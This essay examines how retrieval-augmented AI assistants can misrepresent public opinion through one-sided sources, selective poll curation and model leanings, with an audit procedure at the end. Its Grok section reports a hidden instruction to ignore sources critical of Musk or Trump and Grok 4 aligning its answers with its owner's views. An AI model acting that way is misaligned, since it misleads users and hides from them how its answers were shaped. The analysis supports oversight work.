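Fact-checking an answer one claim at a time can miss a slant, because each claim in a slanted answer may be true. The usual automatic scores for RAG can miss it too. RAGAS, one set of these scores, measures whether the answer agrees with the retrieved documents (faithfulness), whether it addresses the question (relevance), and how good the retrieval was (context precision and recall). An answer that accurately repeats five one-sided documents can get full marks for faithfulness. A low recall score could reveal a missing side, but only if the reference answer includes that side.

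Agrawal and colleagues give the example of asking which leadership qualities matter most in the head of a start-up. An answer that lists only traditionally masculine traits could score very well on all of these measures.

Yang and colleagues report some direct evidence of the blind spot. In a test with no slanted documents added, they compared answers produced with ordinary retrieval to answers produced with a more balanced selection of documents and an instruction to be even-handed. Another model rated the answers on five-point scales. The balanced system raised the rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.00 to 4.51, but the ratings for source support and accuracy changed by less than 0.04. A company that tracked only those two ratings would have seen almost no difference between the systems.

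Software that screens for suspicious documents doesn't help much with a one-sided set. Some defences discard documents whose content differs from the rest of the results, but a true, one-sided document on the right topic looks much like the others.

### What the search leaves out

A set of documents can be one-sided without anyone having added anything. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested six retrievers (programs that pick documents for a query) on a collection with equal numbers of statements for and against each proposition. When a retriever found a relevant statement, that statement supported the proposition 58.5% of the time on average (range 55.5% to 66.1%). The supporting and opposing figures for one retriever add up to more than 100%, so there is an error, but excluding that retriever only changes the average to 59%.

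This bias is modest by itself. If each of five documents had an independent 58.5% chance of being supportive, all five would be supportive 7% of the time, compared with 3% for an even-handed search.

Retrievers do much worse when tested on whole sets of results. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) tested whether the first five passages covered every perspective on 3,208 questions from surveys and debate collections, which averaged 2.3 perspectives each. The best combination of retriever and document collection covered them all for 39.5% of questions, and the worst for 4%. The missing views were mostly present in the document collection. With the web collection, the pooled top 100 results from several retrievers covered every perspective for 89% of questions.

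Part of the failure is that some retrieved passages are irrelevant. On the questions adapted from Pew surveys, which had two perspectives each, only 65% of the best system's passages contained either view. But if each passage independently had a 65% chance of containing a view, and that view was equally likely to be on either side, both sides would appear among five passages 72% of the time. They actually appeared 34% of the time. The passages returned for a question evidently tend to share a side, and when a retriever missed one side, it was usually the opposing one.

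The wording of the query is probably much of the reason. Chen and Choi found that searching with a supporting statement brought up more supporting passages, and searching with an opposing statement brought up more opposing ones. A query about whether something should be legal looks more like a page arguing that it should be than one arguing that it shouldn't. To counter this, the researchers tried sending several queries written by GPT-4, one worded for each side. For one retriever on the web collection, full coverage rose from 30.6% to 33.7%. Other combinations of retriever and collection improved more or got worse. The retrievers in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current products.

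### How far five documents can go

If five documents are drawn at random and each gives one person's opinion, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them includes a view held by 20% of people. For a view held by 10%, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and it takes 29 documents to bring it below 5%.

In a set of five documents, each one makes up 20% of the total, so a view that 10% of people hold gets either no space or at least twice its share.

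Commercial assistants collect more than five documents. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed chat histories donated by 613 people. When the assistants searched the web, ChatGPT gathered an average of 43 web addresses per prompt, Grok 41, Claude 17 and DeepSeek 14. A random draw of 14 would miss the 10% view 23% of the time, and a draw of 43 would miss it 1% of the time.

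Those percentages are too optimistic, because search results are not independent draws. Ten sites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. The answers also cited only about one to eight pages on average, depending on the product, far fewer than the search had returned. A user can't tell from the citations how many pages shaped an answer. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from three of the companies' models had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The number of documents that shape an answer is probably between the number cited and the number returned.

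### Two for, two against, one neutral

Yang and colleagues propose correcting the skew after the search and before the model answers. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then takes the highest-ranked documents from each category: two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If it can't fill a category, it looks down to rank 50, and if that fails, it uses the next best document of any kind. The full method also instructs the model to weigh both sides evenly.

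With the additions at 18.9%, the stance scores were as follows:

| Added documents | No correction | Quota only | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | −0.325 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The full method brought every score to within 0.07 of zero with the four other companies' models. The improvement was clear at every level of added documents except the lowest, where it could be due to chance. On a graphics processor, labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer.

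The quota works by reserving places for documents from the other side, not by excluding the added documents. On average, about one of the five documents chosen was still an added one. A standard method for increasing variety, which penalises documents that resemble those already chosen, selected slightly fewer of the opposing additions (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99 with the quota) but left a score of −0.148. Five documents can use different words and arguments and still all agree. With supporting additions, the two methods did about equally well.

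The quota depends on the labels, and the classifier labelled about 90% of the added documents correctly. For a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mislabelled them as opposing because of their harsh language. They filled the two opposing places, so the model received four documents in favour, one neutral and none against. For a question about birth control, the top 50 documents included no neutral one, so a third supporting document filled the place. Such shortages were rare, occurring in 10 of 420 cases, but they would presumably be more common for subjects with fewer pages.

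### An opinion split 80 to 20

The experiment treats a score of 0 as the goal. That makes sense for a debate, but not for a public that has largely made up its mind. Suppose that 80% of people favour a policy and 20% oppose it:

| | For | Neutral | Against | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 0% | 20% | +0.60 |
| Equal quota | 2 documents | 1 document | 2 documents | 0 |
| Proportional quota | 4 documents | 0 documents | 1 document | +0.60 |

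The equal quota makes a lopsided split look even, an error known as *false balance*. Its Wasserstein distance from this public is 0.60, while the proportional quota matches the public exactly. A model working from the equal set could easily tell the user that the country is divided, and that answer would count as a complete success by the experiment's criteria.

The proportional quota has its own drawback, because one document has to represent a fifth of the public. If that document is badly written, the minority looks foolish, and if the classifier has mislabelled it, the minority's view is missing from the set. One document also can't show much variety within the minority. People may oppose assisted dying for religious reasons or because they think end-of-life care is too poor for the choice to be free, and one page will often cover only one of these. For a view that 10% of people hold,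 the quota is half a document, so the software needs a rule, such as giving at least one place to any view above 5%. That rule exaggerates small minorities, but leaving them out seems worse.

The proportional quota is right for the question "what do people think?" The equal quota is better for "what are the arguments?", because an argument isn't any weaker for having few supporters. The user in Manchester might ask both questions in one conversation, so the software would have to choose a quota for each question. Neither quota is suitable for a factual question, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease. The equal quota would give a false claim as much space as a true one, and the proportional quota would weight claims by popularity instead of evidence.

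A proportional quota also needs to be based on a poll, because a campaign can shift the mix in the collection by publishing more. If a topic has 20 documents on each side and a campaign adds ten supporting ones, the split becomes 60 to 40, and a quota based on the collection gives the model three documents for and two against. An equal quota would stay at two and two however many documents the campaign added, which explains much of its success in the experiment. Where no poll exists, an equal quota is the safer choice, provided the answer includes a warning that the number of documents doesn't show how many people hold each view.

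With a good poll, a curator can avoid the dilemma by using the poll for the percentages and an equal number of documents from each side for the reasons. The model can then report that 80% are in favour and still explain the opposition properly. The studies here did not test this arrangement. The main risk is that four articles, two from each side, might outweigh one poll in the model's answer, so the operator should instruct the model to take percentages only from polls and check that it does.

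### The model's own leanings

A balanced set of documents doesn't guarantee a balanced answer, because the model brings leanings of its own. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a simple sum predicts the lean of a model's answers to political questions quite well:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *L*

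*R* is the average lean of the answers, from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). *E*₁ is the average lean of the documents in first place, *E*₂ of those in second place, and so on. Each weight *w* measures how strongly the documents in that place influence the answers, and *L* is roughly the model's own lean.

Because the weights differ, the order of the documents matters. In an invented example, a model has weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a lean of −0.2. Two conservative documents, then a neutral one, then two liberal ones give a sum of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = +0.1. The same five documents in reverse order give −0.5. A quota should therefore come with a random or alternating order. Two of the four models in the study gave most weight to the first political documents, while the other two spread the weight more widely.

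The researchers asked these models 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, and retrieved documents from a collection with equal numbers of statements from each side. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.72 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.80, where negative scores are liberal. With five retrieved documents, they scored −0.25 and −0.42. Gemma 2 and Mistral refused most questions without documents, and scored −0.14 and −0.37 with five. Retrieval moved the strongest leanings towards the middle, but all four models still leaned liberal, partly because the top search results also leaned slightly liberal (−0.12). These models are small and old, and larger ones may follow their documents either more closely or less closely.

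It is better to keep the feed representative and treat a model's liberal lean as a separate fault for the developer to fix. A curator could cancel the lean by supplying extra conservative documents, but the feed itself would then be slanted and would need a new slant for every new model.

A model's leanings also vary with the country it comes from and the language of the question. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues without giving them any documents. The Chinese model DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, while most of the others took the opposite side on most of them. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers asked the same questions in both languages, and the model's stance reversed in 36.7% of cases.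 In the dispute over the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o-mini backed Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

Some of these stances are easy to change. A one-line argument against the model's position changed its stance in 45 of 216 cases, but one line for each side changed it in 37, so many of the changes may come from general instability rather than persuasion. An operator who serves several countries should give the model the same question and documents in every language it will use.

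### The user's wording and instructions to be balanced

The way users phrase a question also tilts the results. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions about the same news story from the same angle, one slanted left and one slanted right. In one pair about fairness and the minimum wage, the left-leaning question mentioned people escaping poverty and the right-leaning one mentioned lost jobs. Although the collection had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story, all six retrievers returned more articles that matched the question's slant.

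The effect was small, with a gap of 0.023 to 0.045 between the two kinds of question on a scale from −2 to +2. Replacing one left-leaning article in ten with a right-leaning one moves a set of results by 0.2, so the gap amounts to one swapped article for every four to nine pairs of questions. An operator can probably reduce the gap by having the model search with a neutral version of the question, but too neutral a version could lose what the user wanted to know.

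Telling the model to be balanced is the easiest remedy but the least effective. Yang and colleagues tested their instruction without the quota, warning the model that the documents might be unbalanced and telling it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The score fell from +0.373 to +0.256 with supporting documents added, and barely moved with opposing ones, from −0.325 to −0.291. As with the trusted-site list in Iceland, an instruction did much less than enforcement would have.

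An instruction can change how a model treats the documents it is given, but if all five are on one side, the model has nothing from the other side to weigh. If it fills the gap from memory, it is again describing opinion as it stood when its training text ended. Telling the model to name the missing side and search for it would be more useful. The experiment's rules did not allow this, so how well it would work is unknown.

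## Who controls the sources and what power that gives

Because answers tend to lean the way the documents do, anyone who chooses the documents has some influence over the answers. This matters most when an answer claims to describe what the public thinks. The argument that this gives curators a worrying kind of power has five steps:

1. The model treats the opinions it retrieves as evidence of what people currently value.
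2. It gives advice, or acts, on that evidence.
3. A curator can change the evidence without retraining the model.
4. Few outsiders can see the change.
5. So the curator can steer the model while the model appears to follow the public.

Suppose an MP's office asks an assistant for a briefing on assisted dying that takes the public's values into account. The briefing's description of the public could depend on whether the search returned the Ipsos page or the LifeNews one. Either version would cite a real survey, and the MP would have no reason to suspect that a search ranking determined which one appeared.

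### Advice, action and fixed principles

The experiment in *Factual Yet One-Sided* supports the first step. However, a commercial assistant also draws on its training, which should reduce the effect on older subjects but not much on recent ones.

The second step depends on the task. Public opinion matters when someone asks for a policy that residents would accept, a speech that won't offend, or a summary of what constituents want, but not when they ask to convert a recipe or fix a spreadsheet. It matters even more if the model acts on its conclusion, for example by sorting a council's correspondence into mainstream and fringe views.

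Models' fixed principles limit the curator's power in the worst cases. Developers train models to be honest and to refuse to help with serious harm, whatever the polls show. If a curator supplied evidence that 90% of a town wanted to drive out a religious minority, a well-trained model should still refuse to help, even if the majority were larger.

However, principles of this kind rarely settle questions such as whether a town should close a street to cars or how heavily a country should tax inheritance, and these are where consulting the public makes most sense. Some principles also depend on the feed. A model trained to present every widely held view fairly needs data on which views are widely held. If the curator's selection makes a view held by 15% of people appear to be held by 2%, the model can leave it out and still follow its principle.

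A developer could remove the curator's influence by training the model to ignore retrieved opinion. But the model would then describe the public as it was when the training text ended, which is the problem the feed was meant to solve.

### Picking five polls out of twenty

A curator can exploit the third step using only accurate material. Suppose twenty pollsters each interview a random sample of 1,000 adults about a policy that exactly half the public supports. Their results will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 50/√1000, or 1.58 percentage points.

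With twenty draws from a normal distribution, the five highest are on average 1.867, 1.408, 1.131, 0.921 and 0.745 standard deviations above the true value. The mean of those five numbers is 1.214. A curator who admits only the five most favourable polls therefore shifts the average by

1.214 × 1.58 = 1.9 points

Real polls differ by more than chance, because pollsters word their questions differently and have house effects. If these add an independent spread with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total is √(1.58² + 4²), or 4.30 points, and the shift becomes

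1.214 × 4.30 = 5.2 points

| Polls admitted | Average with chance alone | Average with wording and house effects |
|---|---|---|
| Five most favourable | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| All twenty | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Five least favourable | 48.1% | 44.8% |

Two curators could start with the same twenty honest polls, pick five each, and report majorities of about 55 to 45 in opposite directions. Each selection would look precise, because five polls with 5,000 interviews in total have a nominal margin of error of only ±1.4 points. A fact-checker who opened all five would find every number correct.

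A curator might be able to change how much support a bill appears to have without looking at the poll results. A rule such as "use only polls that mention the safeguards in the bill" sounds responsible, but if mentioning safeguards raises support, it could have much the same effect as choosing the polls with the highest support. Someone who wanted to show lower support could choose a different rule that sounds just as responsible.

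Selecting only favourable polls shifts the result more when there are more polls to choose from. With a hundred polls, the five most favourable would average about 8.7 points too high. With two, picking the more favourable one adds only 2.4 points on average. Most questions about values attract one or two polls a year, so there are often few to choose from. Where there are many polls, an outsider can more easily notice that some are missing.

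News stories and public statements leave far more room for selection, because there are thousands of them and no complete set, like the full set of twenty, to compare a selection against.

### Grok and its owner

The best-documented changes to a deployed model's sources come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. They range from deliberate editorial policy to a change that nobody seems to have intended.

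In February 2025, users of X found a new line in Grok 3's *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Euronews (2025) checked and found that it was gone.

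xAI's account may well be true, but it is hardly comforting. It means that one employee, acting alone, could exclude a whole category of evidence from a widely used product by typing a sentence.

The instruction to block sources didn't fully work. In an archived conversation that Euronews describes, Grok's responses revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Blocking sources doesn't erase what a model learned in training, but for an event from last week, the model would have had only the sources it was allowed to use.

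By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation and instead answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) infers from the consistency of the new answers that xAI changed them on purpose. That is possible, but the evidence is thin, because a careful model might reasonably give the same answer without xAI's intervention.

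xAI changed Grok deliberately in July 2025. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that xAI was now instructing it to assume some information from the media was biased. The New York Times tested the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. A version for businesses, without these editorial instructions, answered much more neutrally.

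The test shows that instructions can shift answers without retraining. xAI had also told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, so the test can't show how much of the shift came from telling it to distrust the media. The control wasn't very precise either. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, moved to the left.

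Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's views. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his regular concerns.

The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4, released that same July, which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. As Willison (2025) describes in *Grok*, the model searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked a question about the same conflict, 54 of the 64 citations (84%) concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance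 on Sensitive Topics*. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other contested subjects.

xAI's instructions did not ask for this. Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, which never mentioned Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. He guessed that the model knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so turned to him when asked for an opinion of its own. The wording of the question supports this guess. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments from both sides. In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

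The searches clearly happened, but they don't prove that Musk's posts decided the answer. heise online's *Controversial topics* points out that the reasoning a model displays does not always reliably show how it reached its conclusion.

xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. In a statement on 15 July, it said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as Grok it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a comment in the system prompt had already called this "not the desired policy" and promised a fix to the model itself. In the meantime, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

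Both blame and the choice of remedy depend on whether the influence was designed or accidental. A rule requiring approval for every change might have stopped the line added in February, but not the searches for Musk's posts, because nobody had written an instruction that would have needed approval. While those searches continued, Musk could influence the evidence by posting on X.

These cases support the third step of the argument much better than the last. Grok 4 gave its answer as its own opinion, without claiming that the public agreed. To steer a model in the public's name, a curator would have to apply the same kind of filter to questions about what people think.

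### Whether anyone would notice

Outsiders caught both the February instruction and the searches for Musk's posts within days, which is evidence against the fourth step. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should in the February case, because xAI let users see the prompt. The Decoder objects that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. The searches in July appeared on the user's screen.

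Other ways of changing a feed leave much less visible evidence. If the owner of a search index lowers a newspaper's ranking, or an operator drops a pollster from a closed list, the system prompt stays the same and the remaining sources look normal.

Users can check citations, but only to sources the curator let in. A reader who checked all five polls in the example above would learn nothing about the other fifteen. Readers also may not be able to tell who is behind a cited source. Novaknown gives the example of The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, which both covered Alaska's Senate race in 2026. It took a local newspaper's reporting to identify their backers as American Independent Media and the Republican-aligned One Nation.

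Competition between AI companies is a better safeguard. If one assistant reports 55% support and another reports 45%, anyone who asks both will know something is wrong. Journalists and researchers make these comparisons for everyone else, as the New York Times did with Grok.

But competition gives companies a reason to fix only the faults that customers notice and dislike. In the 2025 data on AI search, users' choices between answers were not significantly related to the slant of the outlets cited. Some customers may also prefer an assistant that agrees with them. And rivals can rely on the same bad source, as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did with Wedgewood's invented polls.

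One company's choices can also reach its rivals' users. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on the same subjects, using nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited English pages. The researchers found that Grokipedia drew on more right-leaning news sources, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*.

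ChatGPT then began citing Grokipedia. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that the marketing firm Profound estimated Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.01% to 0.02%, up since mid-November. That is at most one citation in 5,000, so its influence was tiny. OpenAI replied that its search aims for a broad range of sources and viewpoints, and that it has programmes to filter out low-credibility sources (Herter, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia used as source in ChatGPT answers*).

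The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. A curator can probably shift a model's account of public opinion by several points on questions that the model's principles leave open, and can keep doing so until someone checks what the feed leaves out. That could matter a great deal on a closely divided question, but it is far less than the power to make the model believe or do anything the curator likes.

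### Publishers and rating firms

A publisher's main power is to refuse access to its content. The BBC, Britain's largest news source, kept itself out of ChatGPT by blocking access. A licence can give one AI company access that its rivals lack, although it is uncertain how far licences change what models cite. Publishers can also choose which AI companies to work with. The fact-checking site Snopes stops most chatbots from collecting its pages but agreed to work with one run by NewsGuard.

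Publishers have limited power over what an AI system reports. They can block crawlers from their own pages, but other outlets usually repeat their news, and they have no say in how the model words an answer. Blocking could have a larger effect on polls. If a newspaper commissions a survey and blocks crawlers from the full tables, the feed may get only the headline figure from another outlet's story, without the question wording a curator needs to judge it.

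Rating firms have less influence over chatbots than it may appear. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its scores would appear next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month and covers more than 13,000 sites, adds the scores. OpenAI and Google did not build them in. A subscriber sees a warning beside an unreliable source, but only after the model has written its answer, and the score plays no part in choosing the source.

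A month later, NewsGuard (2026) launched NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sites NewsGuard rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has assessed. A bad rating therefore excludes a site from the chatbot's sources altogether. NewsGuard also promises publishers half the revenue when the chatbot cites them, so its ratings determine who can earn money from the product.

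Excluding two thirds of the rated sites isn't suspicious in itself, because many of them may be hoaxes or propaganda. But NewsGuard's nine criteria concern basic journalistic practice, and outlets that meet them can still give a lopsided picture of what people think. The company says its list includes opinion sites from across the political spectrum, and the libertarian magazine Reason is among its launch partners. That is encouraging, but the information comes from a press release and doesn't show what share of the list each viewpoint makes up.

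A rating firm would have much more power if a large AI company used its scores to rank search results. One firm's judgement could then remove a source from the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. If several AI companies bought the same scores, users could not get the source back by switching assistants.

### Governments as customers

A government can influence sources by setting conditions on the chatbots it buys, without regulating the ones the public uses. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. Models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into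 outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

The memo covers language models that federal agencies procure. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it does not cover the regulation of AI outside government. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) was applying it to its purchasing by May.

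The memo requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may choose to ask for more, including system prompts and features that make the model cite its sources. The memo does not require vendors to list the polls or outlets that their models retrieve.

In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause that came closer to regulating opinion feeds directly. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the draft barred contractors from intentionally introducing partisan or ideological judgements through system prompts or the documents used for RAG. It also set duties for the company that chooses those documents, called an "LLM System Integrator",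 as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

Such a rule could protect users or threaten them, depending on who enforces it. Under a fair reading, it would have forbidden an instruction to ignore sources critical of the president. But an administration that regarded ordinary newspapers as partisan could have used the same rule to get them removed as sources.

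The final version, which took effect on 19 October, mostly drops this language. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes its outputs materially more biased, which would presumably include a change of sources. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the final version also removes the integrator and the other defined roles.

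But the government kept a lot of discretion. It may test the model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. A vendor that wants to keep its contract might therefore avoid sources that officials dislike, even if no one tells it to.

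The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover tools that contractors use only internally, or the chatbots the public uses. But a company could decide that keeping separate sources for officials and the public is too much trouble, and the government's preferences would then reach the public too. This concern is plausible but so far speculative. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

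An official list of approved sources would be a much more direct form of control, but the OMB memo doesn't contain one. The nearest example here is Iceland's trusted list. The state funds the service that used it, but the service is formally independent and the list was only a preference.

Pressure on pollsters would be harder to spot than any list, because it acts before a curator chooses anything. In the earlier example, twenty polls had a total spread of 4.30 points. If a government frightened pollsters into withholding the ten least favourable results, the average of the other ten would be about 3.3 points too high. A scrupulous curator who included every published poll would then report 53.3% support for a policy that half the country supports, and nothing in the published record would reveal the problem. A government could also stop asking an awkward question in its own surveys, which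 are often the best check on everyone else's.

### When AI answers change what later polls find

The feed can also change the public opinion it describes, because people who read AI answers also answer polls. If an assistant overstates support for a policy, some readers may adopt what they think is the majority view, or find its one-sided arguments persuasive. The next poll will record their new opinions, and the feed will pass that poll to the model as evidence.

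For the effect of believing in a false majority, a simple model is

change in support = *r* × *k* × *b*

where *r* is the share of adults who see the answer, *b* is the error in the reported figure, and *k* is how many points support rises among those people for each point of error. The 5.2-point error from picking polls can stand in for *b*.

A Pew survey from February 2026, cited by Novaknown, gives a rough figure for *r*: 13% of American adults said they got news from chatbots. If all of them saw the inflated figure and support among them rose by the full 5.2 points (*k* = 1), national support would rise by 0.13 × 5.2, or about 0.7 points. With *k* at 0.1, it would rise by 0.07 points, which is too small for any ordinary poll to detect.

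The 13% is a poor measure of exposure, however. It overstates exposure because many of these people will never ask about a given policy, but it may also miss people who read the AI summaries above search results without thinking of them as chatbots.

Small effects could still accumulate. Suppose the curator picks the five most favourable polls every year. Each year's polls centre on the new level of support, so the reported figure stays 5.2 points above that level and keeps raising it. Over ten years, support would rise by about 0.7 points with *k* at 0.1, and by nearly 7 with *k* at 1. This assumes that people don't return to their earlier views and that nobody reacts against the reported majority, though some people campaign harder when they think they are losing.

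Arguments could sway opinion more than the reported percentage does. If one-sided answers moved a tenth of the 13% to the same side, national support for that side would rise by 1.3 points. A researcher would need two random-sample polls of about 23,200 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and the polls still couldn't show whether chatbots caused it.

The size of the loop is unknown. NewsGuard's election audit counted citations and did not measure whether anyone believed the answers. A good test would give random groups of users answers drawn from different feeds for several months, then poll everyone. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to do this, but deliberately giving some users a slanted feed would be hard to justify.

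AI answers can also enter polls more directly, when respondents use a chatbot to fill in the survey, but this seems to be rare among ordinary respondents.

If slanted feeds turn out to have a large effect on public opinion, better polling will not undo it. An accurate poll will report the changed opinion, and a curator who had nothing to do with the original slant will be right to include that poll.

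## Auditing the sources and limiting the curator's discretion

An audit can measure how much the curator's choices affect the model's answers to users, and it can remove some of those choices. It can't recover what people would have thought if they had never read an AI answer. In the five-step procedure below, the curator does the first two steps before the model answers anything, outsiders should do the next two, and the fifth determines who makes the final decision.

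### 1. Fix the rules before the results are known

A curator should write the inclusion rules before seeing the polls they will apply to, publish them, and then admit every poll that qualifies. For questions about a whole country, the rules could be as short as this:

- Admit every poll of all adults whose interviews ended in the past 24 months, if the pollster has supplied the items in step 2 and the individual answers.
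- Where a pollster has asked the same question more than once, use its latest poll.
- Treat two questions as the same only if two people who haven't seen the results agree that they are.
- Give the polls weights that depend only on their methods and dates.
- Remove a poll at once if there is good evidence that someone made it up.

Each later change to a rule needs an entry in a public log, with the date, the old and new wording, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. The entry should also give the feed's main figures under both versions, so that readers can see and question the effect if, for example, a harmless-looking change moves support for assisted dying from 61% to 66%.

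Publishing the rules late defeats the purpose. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, an article by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Italy's communications regulator faulted the online marketplace Refurbed for publishing its main ranking criteria only after the ranking was in use. A curator can prove the date of the rules by leaving a copy with a library or an archive.

| Way of picking polls | Do fixed rules stop it? |
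|---|---|
| Dropping a qualifying poll because of its result | Yes |
| Closing the collection on a convenient day | Yes, if the rules set the dates |
| Deciding that an awkward poll asked a different question | Mostly, if the people comparing questions can't see the results |
| Changing a rule later for a plausible reason | No, but the log shows the effect |
| Writing a rule that suits pollsters known to lean one way | No |
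| A sponsor withholding its unfavourable polls | No |

The fifth row matters because a curator can build bias into rules that are fixed in advance. In the earlier example, picking the five most favourable of twenty polls raised the average by 5.2 points, mostly because of wording and house effects, which had a spread of 4 points. A curator who knows the industry can predict much of those effects. A rule that admitted the five pollsters with the most favourable wording and house effects would still raise the average by 1.214 × 4, or 4.9 points, so fixing the rules in advance would have removed almost none of the shift.

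The remedy is to use the same rules for every topic and never name pollsters in them. Requiring polls to mention a bill's safeguards might help supporters of assisted dying, but it would make little sense for polls on income tax. Uniform rules won't prevent a rule from favouring one party on every subject, for example by admitting only an interview method that reaches more of that party's voters, but Step 4 can catch such a rule.

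### 2. Require pollsters to disclose their methods

AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* is a voluntary scheme whose members promise to publish the details of their methods along with their results. The current list has twelve items:

| Item | What the pollster must disclose |
|---|---|
| Type of research | Survey, focus group, AI-assisted interviews and so on |
| Sponsor | Who paid, who did the work, and where the money originally came from |
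| Questions | Exact wording, answer options, and anything beforehand that might affect the answers |
| Population | The rule for who belongs to it, such as place and age |
| Sample | Whether it is random, opt-in, AI-generated or mixed; who supplied it; how the pollster recruited people; quotas and rewards; for random samples, whom it misses |
| Mode | Telephone, web, chatbot and so on, and the languages offered |
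| Dates | When the interviews took place |
| Size and precision | Human responses from each source, and sampling error for random samples |
| Weighting | The variables, and where the target figures came from |
| Quality checks | Screening for bots, duplicates and careless answers, or a statement that there was none |
| Limitations | A statement that the poll has errors nobody has measured |
| Use of AI | What AI did, and how people checked its work |

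AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2023) gives an older version of the list, from April 2021, which has no item on AI or on the number of human responses. The later addition of these items is useful to a curator who excludes AI-generated respondents by rule, because members must now tell readers when some participants weren't human.

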